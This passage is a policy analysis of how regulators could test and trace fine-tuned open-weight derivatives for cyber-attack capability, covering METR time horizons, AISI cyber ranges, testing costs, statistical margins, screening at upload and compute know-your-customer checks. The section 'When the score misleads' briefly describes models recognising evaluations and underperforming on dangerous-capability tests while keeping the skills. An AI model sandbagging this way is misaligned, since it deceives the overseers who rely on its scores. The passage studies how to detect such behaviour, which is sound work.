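To make the scores meaningful, METR compares them with people. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks as quickly as they can. It then fits a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty by how long tasks take a person, and the model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

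If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore two hours at 50% reliability but 30 minutes at 80%, so a law that used time horizons would have to specify both a length and a reliability level. AISI, which measures horizons only for cyber tasks, uses 80%. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a cyber horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

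A horizon is easy for lawmakers to understand, but it is a rough measure. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress hardly changed in that analysis, which reassures forecasters but doesn't help a regulator deciding about one model.

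The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, requires a much larger improvement. A legal threshold of ten minutes would be a bad choice because trivial fine-tuning could push a model across it.

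By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's suite to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. In November it published an update with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

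At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. A suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours would need 300-hour tasks a year later, and timing one person on one of them would take nearly two months. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, work that a program cannot easily check, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long horizon on checkable software tasks therefore does not prove general autonomy.

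### Cyber benchmarks and ranges

Cyber tests differ mainly in how much of an attack the agent has to carry out. Capture-the-flag challenges and similar narrow tasks involve one weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI has 95 of these tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CyberGym goes further by using flaws in real software, and ExploitBench goes further still by requiring a complete working exploit.

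A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must link many steps together. AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, which required a 32-step attack on a company, and Cooling Tower, which required a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither network had active defences, and the agent began with a foothold inside. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

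AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

| Test | What the agent must do | How much room was left |
|---|---|---|
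| AISI's narrow tasks | Exploit one weakness in a small system | Very little for the best closed models by spring 2026 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw in real software | Little for the best open models, which score above 80% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a given flaw into a working exploit | Some in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Attack a small, undefended network in many steps | Little, since one model has completed both |
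| Zero Energy | Find a way through a better-defended network | None for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

A test that the best closed models have saturated can still be useful for testing derivatives. Li and colleagues' three fine-tuned Qwen models scored between 50% and 63% on CyberGym, and the test separates models well at those scores. Testing the strongest open models is beginning to require the harder cyber ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest open model matched a closed model from June on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. A regulator would therefore need tests at several levels of difficulty, and would have to retire the easy ones as open models improved.

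### What an assessment costs

Part of the cost is building the test, which happens only once. Zero Energy took five months of work, according to Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems with an eight-hour limit on each, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, those attempts, which total up to 568 hours, would have cost up to about $57,000. No small modifier could pay for this work, but a government could pay for it once and let everyone use the result.

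Other costs recur with every model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that ran nine models on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or an average of $1.84 each. Hugging Face reports that testing one agent on a set of 50 software problems costs between $4 and $1,600, depending on the model, the scaffold and how much text the agent may produce. Testing an agent on replicating 20 research papers costs about $9,500, including grading.

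Long tasks cost more per attempt. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that running agents on extended AI research problems cost an average of $4.30 per problem for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $33.00 for GLM-5.2 and $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. *InferenceBench* (2026) puts the cost of a full evaluation of one new agent, which is only 12 runs, at $70 to $1,650. But a difficult test need not be expensive. Antipov reports that the fastest successful attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve attempts at that price would cost about $600.

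These figures allow a rough budget for an assessment like METR's. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's price, 1,000 runs would cost $4,300. Two people working full time for two weeks, at the same assumed $100 an hour, would add $16,000, for a total of about $20,000. At GLM-5.2's price, the total would be about $49,000. Many of METR's tasks are short, so running the model could cost less, but the staff cost would not change.

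Training an agent can cost less than assessing it. Training DeepSWE-Preview took about $28,000 worth of chip time, so an assessment could cost somewhat less than the training or nearly twice as much. Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent within a budget of $36, and the cheaper assessment would cost more than 500 times as much. Hugging Face warns that a laboratory able to fine-tune a small model may be unable to afford the agent benchmarks that researchers take seriously. A compute estimate, by contrast, takes a few minutes and costs nothing.

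A requirement to run the full test would therefore be a heavy expense for small projects but a minor one for a company that spends millions on post-training.

### Scores near the line

Suppose the law applies to models that can complete at least 50% of some class of cyber tasks. An examiner picks 40 independent tasks of that class, and the derivative completes 22, or 55%. The 95% margin of error on a score s from n tasks is approximately:

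1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If a model succeeds on 55% of 40 tasks, the margin of error is 15 points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The examiner would need about 380 tasks to reduce the margin to 5 points, because halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

With 40 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 55% would score below the 50% threshold about one time in five, and a model whose true rate is 45% would reach it almost one time in three. With 380 tasks, each error would occur only 2% to 3% of the time. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% would have about an even chance of reaching the threshold regardless of the number of tasks.

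Lawmakers have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must show with 95% confidence that a model is above the line, a 40-task test brings in only models that score 65% or more. If the modifier must show with the same confidence that the model is below the line, any model that scores above 35% is covered. Scores from 15 to 25 out of 40 are inconclusive. A light duty, such as registration, could reasonably apply to models in this range, but a heavy one would need a longer test first.

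Tests with more tasks are hard to find. METR has about 230 tasks and AISI has 95 narrow ones. METR's tasks come from only about 80 families, and a model that can do one task in a family can probably do others, so the tasks provide less information than 230 unrelated ones would. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks would give a margin of error of 2.5 points if they were independent, but they are public.

By the same arithmetic, some published rankings mean little. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap of 2.8 points. Even if all 95 narrow tasks had been at that level, the margin of error on each score would have been about 9 points. Cyber ranges allow even fewer attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero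 Energy are much more informative, since they imply a true rate above about 74%.

A legislature could remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks by defining the threshold as a score on one named list. Only the variation between runs would remain. METR found that GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had an even chance on each mixed task, a single run through 40 tasks split this way would have a margin of error of 9 points, and averaging six runs would reduce it to under 4. A fixed list would make the law easier to apply, but the score would be a weaker guide to what the model can do on other tasks, and the law would depend on keeping that list sound.

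### When the score misleads

Adding more tasks does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The most common fault is weak elicitation, which makes a model look less able than it is. Results depend heavily on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's first two cyber ranges and found that performance rose with the compute used in each attempt, with no plateau. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures cyber horizons and up to 100 million on its ranges. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 reliably completed five of AISI's six longest tasks. Without that limit, it also completed the sixth every time.

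AISI reasonably keeps the low limit so that models from different years can be compared, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. A modifier could adopt the same limit, cite AISI's practice and report a score far below what an attacker would get.

The most thorough way to elicit a model's capabilities is to train it further, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers OpenAI asked to examine the method, assessed whether the experiments could show that fine-tuning would take the model to OpenAI's "High" level. It did not judge whether the release was wise. Hardly any modifier could match that effort, so a legal test would have to accept less thorough elicitation and set a lower threshold to compensate.

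Contamination has the opposite effect, because a model that has seen a test's questions or answers during training gets a score that overstates its ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public and few of the tasks are long, so a developer can raise a model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. METR checked for this by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores were genuine. Still, a law with an eight-hour threshold would have covered Opus 4.6 only if those five tasks were counted.

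A modifier could innocently train a model on a public collection of security exercises and get a misleadingly high score. Modifiers facing a fixed threshold have no reason to do this on purpose, since a higher score could only bring them under the law. Keeping the test tasks secret avoids the problem, but then modifiers cannot find out for themselves whether the law covers them.

A model may also perform below its ability when tested, which makes its score unreliable. Developers have reported that some models' reasoning includes remarks that a task looks like an evaluation, and researchers have trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous skills while keeping the skills. Recognising a test does not lower a capability score unless the model also underperforms, whether because of its own tendencies or because someone trained it to. Examiners of open-weight models can check for this because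 they have the weights. They can train a copy on a few related tasks and see whether its score rises more than so little practice should allow. This check adds to the cost of testing, and a normal result does not prove that the model performed at its full ability.

The most likely cause of low scores is a modifier's incentive not to try hard. An outsider who sees only the final score cannot distinguish a half-hearted test from an honest one done on a tight budget. A law could specify the scaffold, the token limit and the number of attempts, and require modifiers to keep complete records of the runs so that someone else could repeat a sample of them. These rules would make careless testing easier to detect, whoever performs the test, but they would also prevent testers from freely adapting the setup to the model, which good elicitation depends on.

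### Short tests for most derivatives

Most derivatives are far below a dangerous level, and showing this takes far fewer tasks than measuring a model's success rate precisely. Suppose again that the line is at 50%, and that a modifier first runs 20 tasks and may stop if the model completes five or fewer. A model whose true rate is 10% would pass this screen 99% of the time, and one at 20% would pass 80% of the time. A model at the line would pass only about 2% of the time. The screen would cost $37 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, and $660 even at GLM-5.2's price for long research problems.

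For benchmarks made up of simple questions, Hugging Face cites work that cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Agent benchmarks have proved harder to shorten. Using only tasks of medium difficulty, which past models passed between 30% and 70% of the time, reduces the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses a small model to predict from the first steps of an attempt whether it will succeed, and stops the attempt once the prediction is confident enough. On three agent benchmarks, this substantially reduced steps and tokens and left the agents' scores and ranking almost unchanged.

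These studies mostly test whether a shorter benchmark ranks known agents in the same order as the full one. A derivative trained heavily on one narrow skill may not resemble any of those agents, so a short test could misjudge it. *cua-speedrun* checked its shortened benchmarks on agents that weren't used to choose the tasks, but cautions that the selection may need to be rechecked as agents change. A regulator could guard against this by including some exploit-development tasks in every screen and replacing the tasks regularly.

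The screen also helps only when the parent model is weak. A derivative of Kimi K3 would probably complete most of the 20 tasks, and its maker would then have to pay for the longer test or accept that the law applied.

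## Who would test open derivatives

Outsiders who test closed models depend on the developer for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these testers often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. This is much less of a problem with a published derivative, because anyone can download it and test it on their own machines, where the person who made it cannot see the test questions. The large number of open derivatives is a harder problem.

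### Derivatives and testers, counted

People have already published more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives. They add about 200 a day, according to Hugging Face's summer report for 2026, or about 73,000 a year. Qwen's share of new derivatives is 69% under a stricter count. If that share also applied to this broader count, people would be publishing about 106,000 derivatives of all open models a year.

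METR takes one to two weeks to complete a full assessment, so one team could do 26 to 52 a year. Assessing every new Qwen derivative would take at least 1,400 such teams. The European Commission has a Network of Evaluators made up of research institutions, companies and government bodies, and more than 70 organisations attended its first workshop in December 2024. If each finished an assessment every two weeks, they would complete 1,820 a year, enough to cover about nine days of new Qwen derivatives.

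Five kinds of tester could share the work.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Capacity | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier | The derivative and its training data | Varies widely | None | Grows with the number of modifiers | Modifier |
| Upstream developer, before release | Everything about the original, nothing about later changes | High at large companies | Low | One test serves every derivative | Upstream developer |
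| Model hub, at upload | Every public upload and its description | Would have to be hired | Moderate, since hubs want uploads | Enough for short automatic tests | Hub and its customers |
| Private evaluator | Public weights, plus whatever the client provides | High | Depends on who hires it | A few dozen models a year per team | Client or a grant |
| Public body | Public weights, plus any access the law grants | High | High | A handful of models a year so far | Taxpayers |

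### Modifiers and the evaluators they might hire

EU law does not require a modifier below the one-third compute threshold to test anything. Teams that train a model for cyber skill tend to test for it anyway, because they need scores to know whether the training worked. Li and colleagues published their scores, so a duty to report them would have added almost no work for them.

Relying on modifiers to test their own models would miss people who add cyber skill unintentionally, since they have no reason to run a security test. Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers may know too little about the original model to identify the risks of their changes. Modifiers also have an incentive to score low, so a low score proves little. Self-testing is most useful as a source of early warnings, because a high score is good evidence that the derivative is capable.

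A private evaluator would bring more skill and have less stake in the result, but only if the modifier could not choose a lenient one. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares evaluations developed by governments, their contractors, grant-funded outsiders and AI companies. It recommends accreditation, public tools and help matching evaluators with developers.

Europe doesn't yet have an accreditation system for outside evaluators. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission was still asking experts what qualifications and independence it should expect of outsiders who evaluate systemic-risk models. The Code of Practice excuses a company from hiring an outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The European think tank interface calls the evaluation field nascent and wanted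 companies to search for four weeks before using this exemption. A law could hardly require thousands of small modifiers to hire a qualified evaluator when the largest AI companies may fail to find one.

### Public bodies

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers. It alone can enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers that escalate from document requests to evaluations. So far the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when these discussions fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

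The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act when documents don't settle the question, or investigate systemic risks from a model classified as posing them, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

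*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do. If it finds an apparent infringement and the danger is urgent, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

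These powers help little with open derivatives. The European Commission can already download published weights, so the power to demand them matters mainly before release. More importantly, both grounds depend on a legal status that few derivatives have. Most modifiers are not providers, so the office has no compliance to check, and a small derivative is not a systemic-risk model unless the European Commission designates it as one. The office could still download and test such a model for research, but it could not demand the training data or order the modifier to withdraw the model by citing duties the modifier does not have.

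The European Commission also has to find independent testers. Under the new rules, it must consider any contract an expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many people who know how to test advanced models learned by working with the companies that build them. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel directly as testers, and it planned for a panel of 60, according to its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). But panel members also have to advise on classification, testing methods and market surveillance.

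Britain and the United States have more practice with open models and less power over the people who make them. SSTI, an American non-profit, reported that the US government gave CAISI the job of reaching voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators when it renamed the centre in 2025. The centre needs no agreement to test models whose weights are published. Over 2025 and 2026 it tested several DeepSeek models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3. The publications page of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also has an item on GLM-5.3 and now gives the centre's name as CAISSI.

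Every model on that list is an upstream release. The tests mostly measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI wrote that in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. That standard would have excluded Li and colleagues' derivatives, which trailed the best unmodified open models.

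The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much testing two governments can do quickly. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their findings on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

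That is a useful result for a week's work on one important model. The same institutes could not repeat it 200 times a day.

### Screening at upload

A model hub is the only candidate that handles nearly every public derivative when it is published. Hugging Face already scans uploaded files for malware, but these scans do not measure what a model can do. The European Commission says that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to the provider. A hub that hosts other people's models is not their provider, so those rules do not require it to test them.

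A hub could run a short test on each upload. At $37 for a 20-task screen, testing 200 models a day would cost about $2.7 million a year. Larger models would cost more to test, and the hub would need secure machines to run hacking tests.

The greater difficulty is false alarms. Suppose that modifiers upload 100,000 derivatives, of which 10 are dangerous, and that the screen flags 95% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). All these figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured how many derivatives are dangerous.

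Dangerous models flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Harmless models flagged: 99,990 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000

The screen finds nine or ten of the dangerous models, but only about one flagged model in 530 is dangerous. Fully assessing every flagged model at $20,000 each, the earlier estimate for a cheap assessment, would cost $100 million, or more than $10 million per dangerous model found.

A specificity of 95% is realistic for the 20-task screen if most derivatives are weak. Suppose four fifths of harmless derivatives can do 10% of the tasks and the rest can do 20%. The screen, which clears any model that completes five tasks or fewer, would flag about 5% of the harmless derivatives.

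The hub or a regulator could reduce the load by screening only some derivatives. The next table applies the same error rates to four filters. The numbers of models left after each filter are mostly invented. The only real figure behind them is that about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads.

| Which derivatives to screen | Number left | Dangerous ones left | Harmless ones flagged | Dangerous ones found |
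|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 9.5 |
| Those with a capable parent | 20,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 7.6 |
| Those trained on security or agent tasks | 5,000 | 6 | 250 | 5.7 |
| Those described as security tools | 1,000 | 3 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Those with at least 200 downloads | 50,000 | 5 | 2,500 | 4.8 |

The parent filter would miss small models that improve a lot. Li and colleagues' most improved derivative had the weakest parent of the three, so this filter would have excluded it. The filter also depends on a truthful label, which a hub can partly check by comparing the derivative's weights with those of its stated parent.

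Training data is a better clue to what a modifier was trying to do, but the hub sees only what the modifier discloses, which is often little. Filtering by training data would also miss skills that emerge from training on something else.

Filtering models by their claimed purpose creates the least testing work, but it is the worst way to choose which ones to test. It would mostly catch defenders who openly say they have built a security tool, while an attacker could avoid testing by calling the same model a coding assistant.

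The download filter acts too late. Every model starts with zero downloads, and by the time the count reaches 200 there may be 200 copies beyond anyone's control, though an attacker needs only one. Download counts are more useful for deciding which models to retest, because a popular derivative can do more harm if the first test was wrong.

The filters work better together if a model that meets any one condition is screened. Suppose that 24,000 derivatives have a capable parent or relevant training data, and that these include nine of the ten dangerous ones. The screen would flag 1,200 harmless models and find 8.6 dangerous ones. If a model had to meet both conditions, fewer models would be screened, but a developer could avoid screening by making a false statement about the training data.

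The calculation overstates the filters' benefit in one respect, because it holds the error rates constant. Filtering by parent removes the weak models that a short screen clears most easily. A harmless derivative that can do 40% of the tasks, which is below a 50% threshold, would pass the 20-task screen only about 13% of the time. For parents already above the threshold, the tester would have to compare each derivative with its parent rather than with the threshold.

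Tests at upload would miss models that their makers never upload. If one hub tested strictly, some modifiers might also move to a less strict hub in another country.

### Testing the original with a margin

Upstream testing avoids most of this work. The developer examines the original model once, before release, and allows for what later fine-tuning might add:

measured score + allowance for later gains < dangerous level

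If the model passes, nobody who fine-tunes it has to test anything. Suppose the upstream test costs $1 million because it includes a serious attempt to fine-tune the model for harm. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss included such an attempt. If people then make 10,000 derivatives, the test costs $100 per derivative, and the small actors who make some of them pay nothing. The developer also has the staff and the knowledge of the model that most modifiers lack. It can bring in outsiders too, as Z.ai did with vetted security partners during its two weeks of testing GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

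An upstream test has to measure the model with its refusals removed, because resistance to clever prompts does not protect a model that people run on their own machines (NIST, 2026, on GLM-5.2).

Choosing the allowance is much harder, as Li and colleagues' CyberGym results show. If the dangerous level is 60%, an allowance of 10 points would have been right for all three models they trained. It would have blocked the release of Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 54.5% before their training and 63.2% after it, and permitted the release of the other two, which stayed below 60%.

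If the dangerous level is 50% instead, the same allowance would have permitted the two weaker models, which scored 9.8% and 29.1%, but the team trained both to just over 50%. To be safe against the team's largest gain, 41.5 points, the developer would need to withhold any model that scored above 8.5%, which would rule out almost every useful open model.

GLM-5.2 would have been a harder case. It scored 24% on ExploitBench, so it would have passed a test that set the dangerous level at 50% and allowed 20 points for gains from further training. But Z.ai's further training took the same base model to 54%. Few outsiders could afford that much training, but an allowance has to cover the gains that those few could make.

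A developer can estimate the allowance by fine-tuning its own model as an attacker would, but this shows only what current methods can do. The weights stay available for years, while training environments improve and newer models produce better training examples, and the developer cannot correct the allowance after release. Williams and colleagues doubt that upstream developers can predict the risks of every modification.

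By the time somebody invents a better way to train GLM-5.2, however, attackers will probably have a stronger model to download. This makes an imperfect margin more tolerable, though less so for compact models that run on cheap hardware.

Small actors would still bear some of the burden, because upstream developers who must leave a wide margin will withhold some models that students and small companies would have used harmlessly. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on upstream developers could stifle innovation in this way. The margin would also do little in Europe or America unless Chinese companies applied it.

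Testing by the original developer can still reduce the number of derivatives a regulator needs to check. If the developer fine-tuned its model intensively and the model stayed far below the dangerous level of capability, the regulator could reasonably leave ordinary derivatives alone. It would monitor those made with much more compute than the developer tried, or with methods that did not exist at the time of the test.

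### Paying for small actors

The usual objection to testing derivatives is that the cost would fall hardest on the people least able to pay. AI Office officials share the concern in general terms. MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article* reports their view that evaluations should give useful information about risk without burdening developers excessively.

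Public funding would answer most of this objection. The government could run the tests on its own machines and charge modifiers nothing, which would also spare students from containing a hacking agent. The EU already gives small companies free access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop AI systems under an authority's supervision. Its AI Office has also invited bids for technical help, including evaluating the safety and security of agents. A government could extend this approach to free testing for people who fine-tune models, which neither measure provides.

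Subsidies alone would not produce more expert testers, so a public programme would have to save them for the hardest cases. Take the 24,000 derivatives left by the combined filter and test them in three stages:

1. Each model gets the 20-task screen. At $37 a model, this costs about $0.9 million and flags about 1,200.
2. Each flagged model gets a 380-task automatic test, enough to tell a 40% model from a 50% one fairly reliably. At $1.84 a task, this costs $700 a model, or $0.8 million in all. If it is wrong 5% of the time, about 60 harmless models and 8 dangerous ones remain.
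3. Experts spend two weeks on each of the remaining 68, at a cost of about $1.4 million.

The total is about $3 million, and three teams could do the expert work in a year. If the first screen instead flagged half of the 24,000 models because so many had capable parents, the total would rise to about $21 million and the work would need about 24 teams. That is still only about a fifth of the $100 million it would cost to send every model flagged in the unfiltered example straight to experts.

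These estimates optimistically assume that a model that fools one test is no more likely to fool the next. They also assume a supply of 380 sound private tasks, which would probably cost more to build and replace than to run.

Free testing would also give modifiers a reason to submit their models voluntarily, especially if passing protected them from later penalties, but those who expected to fail would have a reason not to.

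## How small actors could be found

A test can show that a derivative is dangerous, but not who made it. A regulator needs the modifier's name and address to enforce a duty against them. The modifier may have given these to a model hub, a cloud company or a hosting service at some point between downloading the original and using the derivative.

### Downloading the original

Most open models can be downloaded without an account, so the hosting site may have only the IP address that requested the files. A developer can instead require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading its model. The site then usually records a username and an email address, which prove little about identity. Once an approved person shares a copy, others can also get the model without logging in.

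A law requiring proof of identity for every download would mostly affect people who never train the model they download. Just Security objects that making developers of open models check their users would destroy the core of open access. Checking only the people who publish derivatives would affect far fewer people. Pirate Face, a site that turns Hugging Face models into file-sharing downloads, lists 7.3 million downloads for Qwen3.8-27B alone. Many of these are probably machines fetching the same files again, but the total is still nearly 70 times the roughly 106,000 derivatives of all open models that people may publish in a year.

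### Renting the chips

Cloud companies have their customers' payment details and records of which chips ran for how long. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that these companies verify the identity of customers with enough compute to train a leading model and report suspicious ones, as banks must do with their clients.

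Egan and Heim suggested that their scheme start at the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. That is nearly 1,800 times the rental cost of the chips that trained DeepSWE-Preview. They acknowledged that the scheme would miss smaller models that help with cyberattacks, but said that covering every model would "capture too much information to be useful".

American policy has also concentrated on large users and foreign customers. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* describes a 2024 proposal that would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. It never took effect. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop companies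 from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips remotely.

Under that rule, an overseas data centre needs a licence to supply Chinese firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). A chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The 64 chips that trained DeepSWE-Preview would come to 8% of that limit.

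Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the US government to require cloud companies to screen all customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). A bill introduced in June would allow but not require the companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

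The number of customers covered would depend on the threshold. Suppose a cloud company rents out 100,000 H100s all year, at 50% utilisation and $3 an hour.

| Compute that brings a check | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Most customers who could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 56 million | $169 million | 15 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 562,000 | $1.7 million | 1,560 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 5,600 | $17,000 | 156,000 |

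The last column is an upper limit, since a few large customers may use most of the chips. But a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, low enough to cover the DeepSWE run, would also cover many people who train nothing. A business that runs a chatbot on eight rented H100s would reach it in a month. Egan and Heim say that cloud companies often cannot tell training from ordinary use, and that some sell "confidential" computing, which prevents them from seeing the customer's data. Wei and colleagues trained a hacking agent for $21, so a cloud company would have to check everyone who spent at least that much to catch it.

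The checks Egan and Heim describe could include home addresses, dates of birth and government identity numbers. It is reasonable to collect these from the directors of a company that spends $50 million on training, but collecting them from tens of thousands of small customers would create a tempting target for thieves. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, cites a breach in Flanders in which an attacker stole the data of about 1.2 million people through a company that served municipal recycling centres.

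Modifiers could also avoid a low threshold by splitting their training runs. A modifier could train for three days with one cloud company, save the weights and continue with another. Some American bank customers similarly began to break up their payments when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Cloud companies could compare their records to detect split runs, though Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this. People who own their chips would avoid the cloud companies' checks.

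A hosted fine-tuning service knows much more about a customer's work than a company that rents out chips, because the customer chooses an open model, sends training data and has the service run the training. The service knows the parent model and who paid, and it can notice a training set full of exploits. A law could ask such services to keep records of customers who train models for offensive security, however little compute they use. Anyone who wants to avoid being recorded can rent chips and use free training software.

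### What hubs know about derivatives

Uploading a derivative links it to a hub account, but the hub often has little reliable information about the model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined over 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 36% had no model card, the page that describes a model, and about 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about the original model. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative cards named the immediate parent, so at most about one model in five had a card that did.

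Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that it was still optional and unverified in July 2026. Counts based on this field therefore understate the number of derivatives. More importantly, if Hugging Face tested only derivatives of capable parents, an uploader could avoid the test by leaving the field blank.

Even when the parent is known, the label may not show whether the uploader trained the model or only compressed it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) predicts missing labels from the rest of a model's metadata with up to 98.9% accuracy. That could help a regulator set aside harmless compressed copies, but the uploader supplies much of that metadata and can falsify it.

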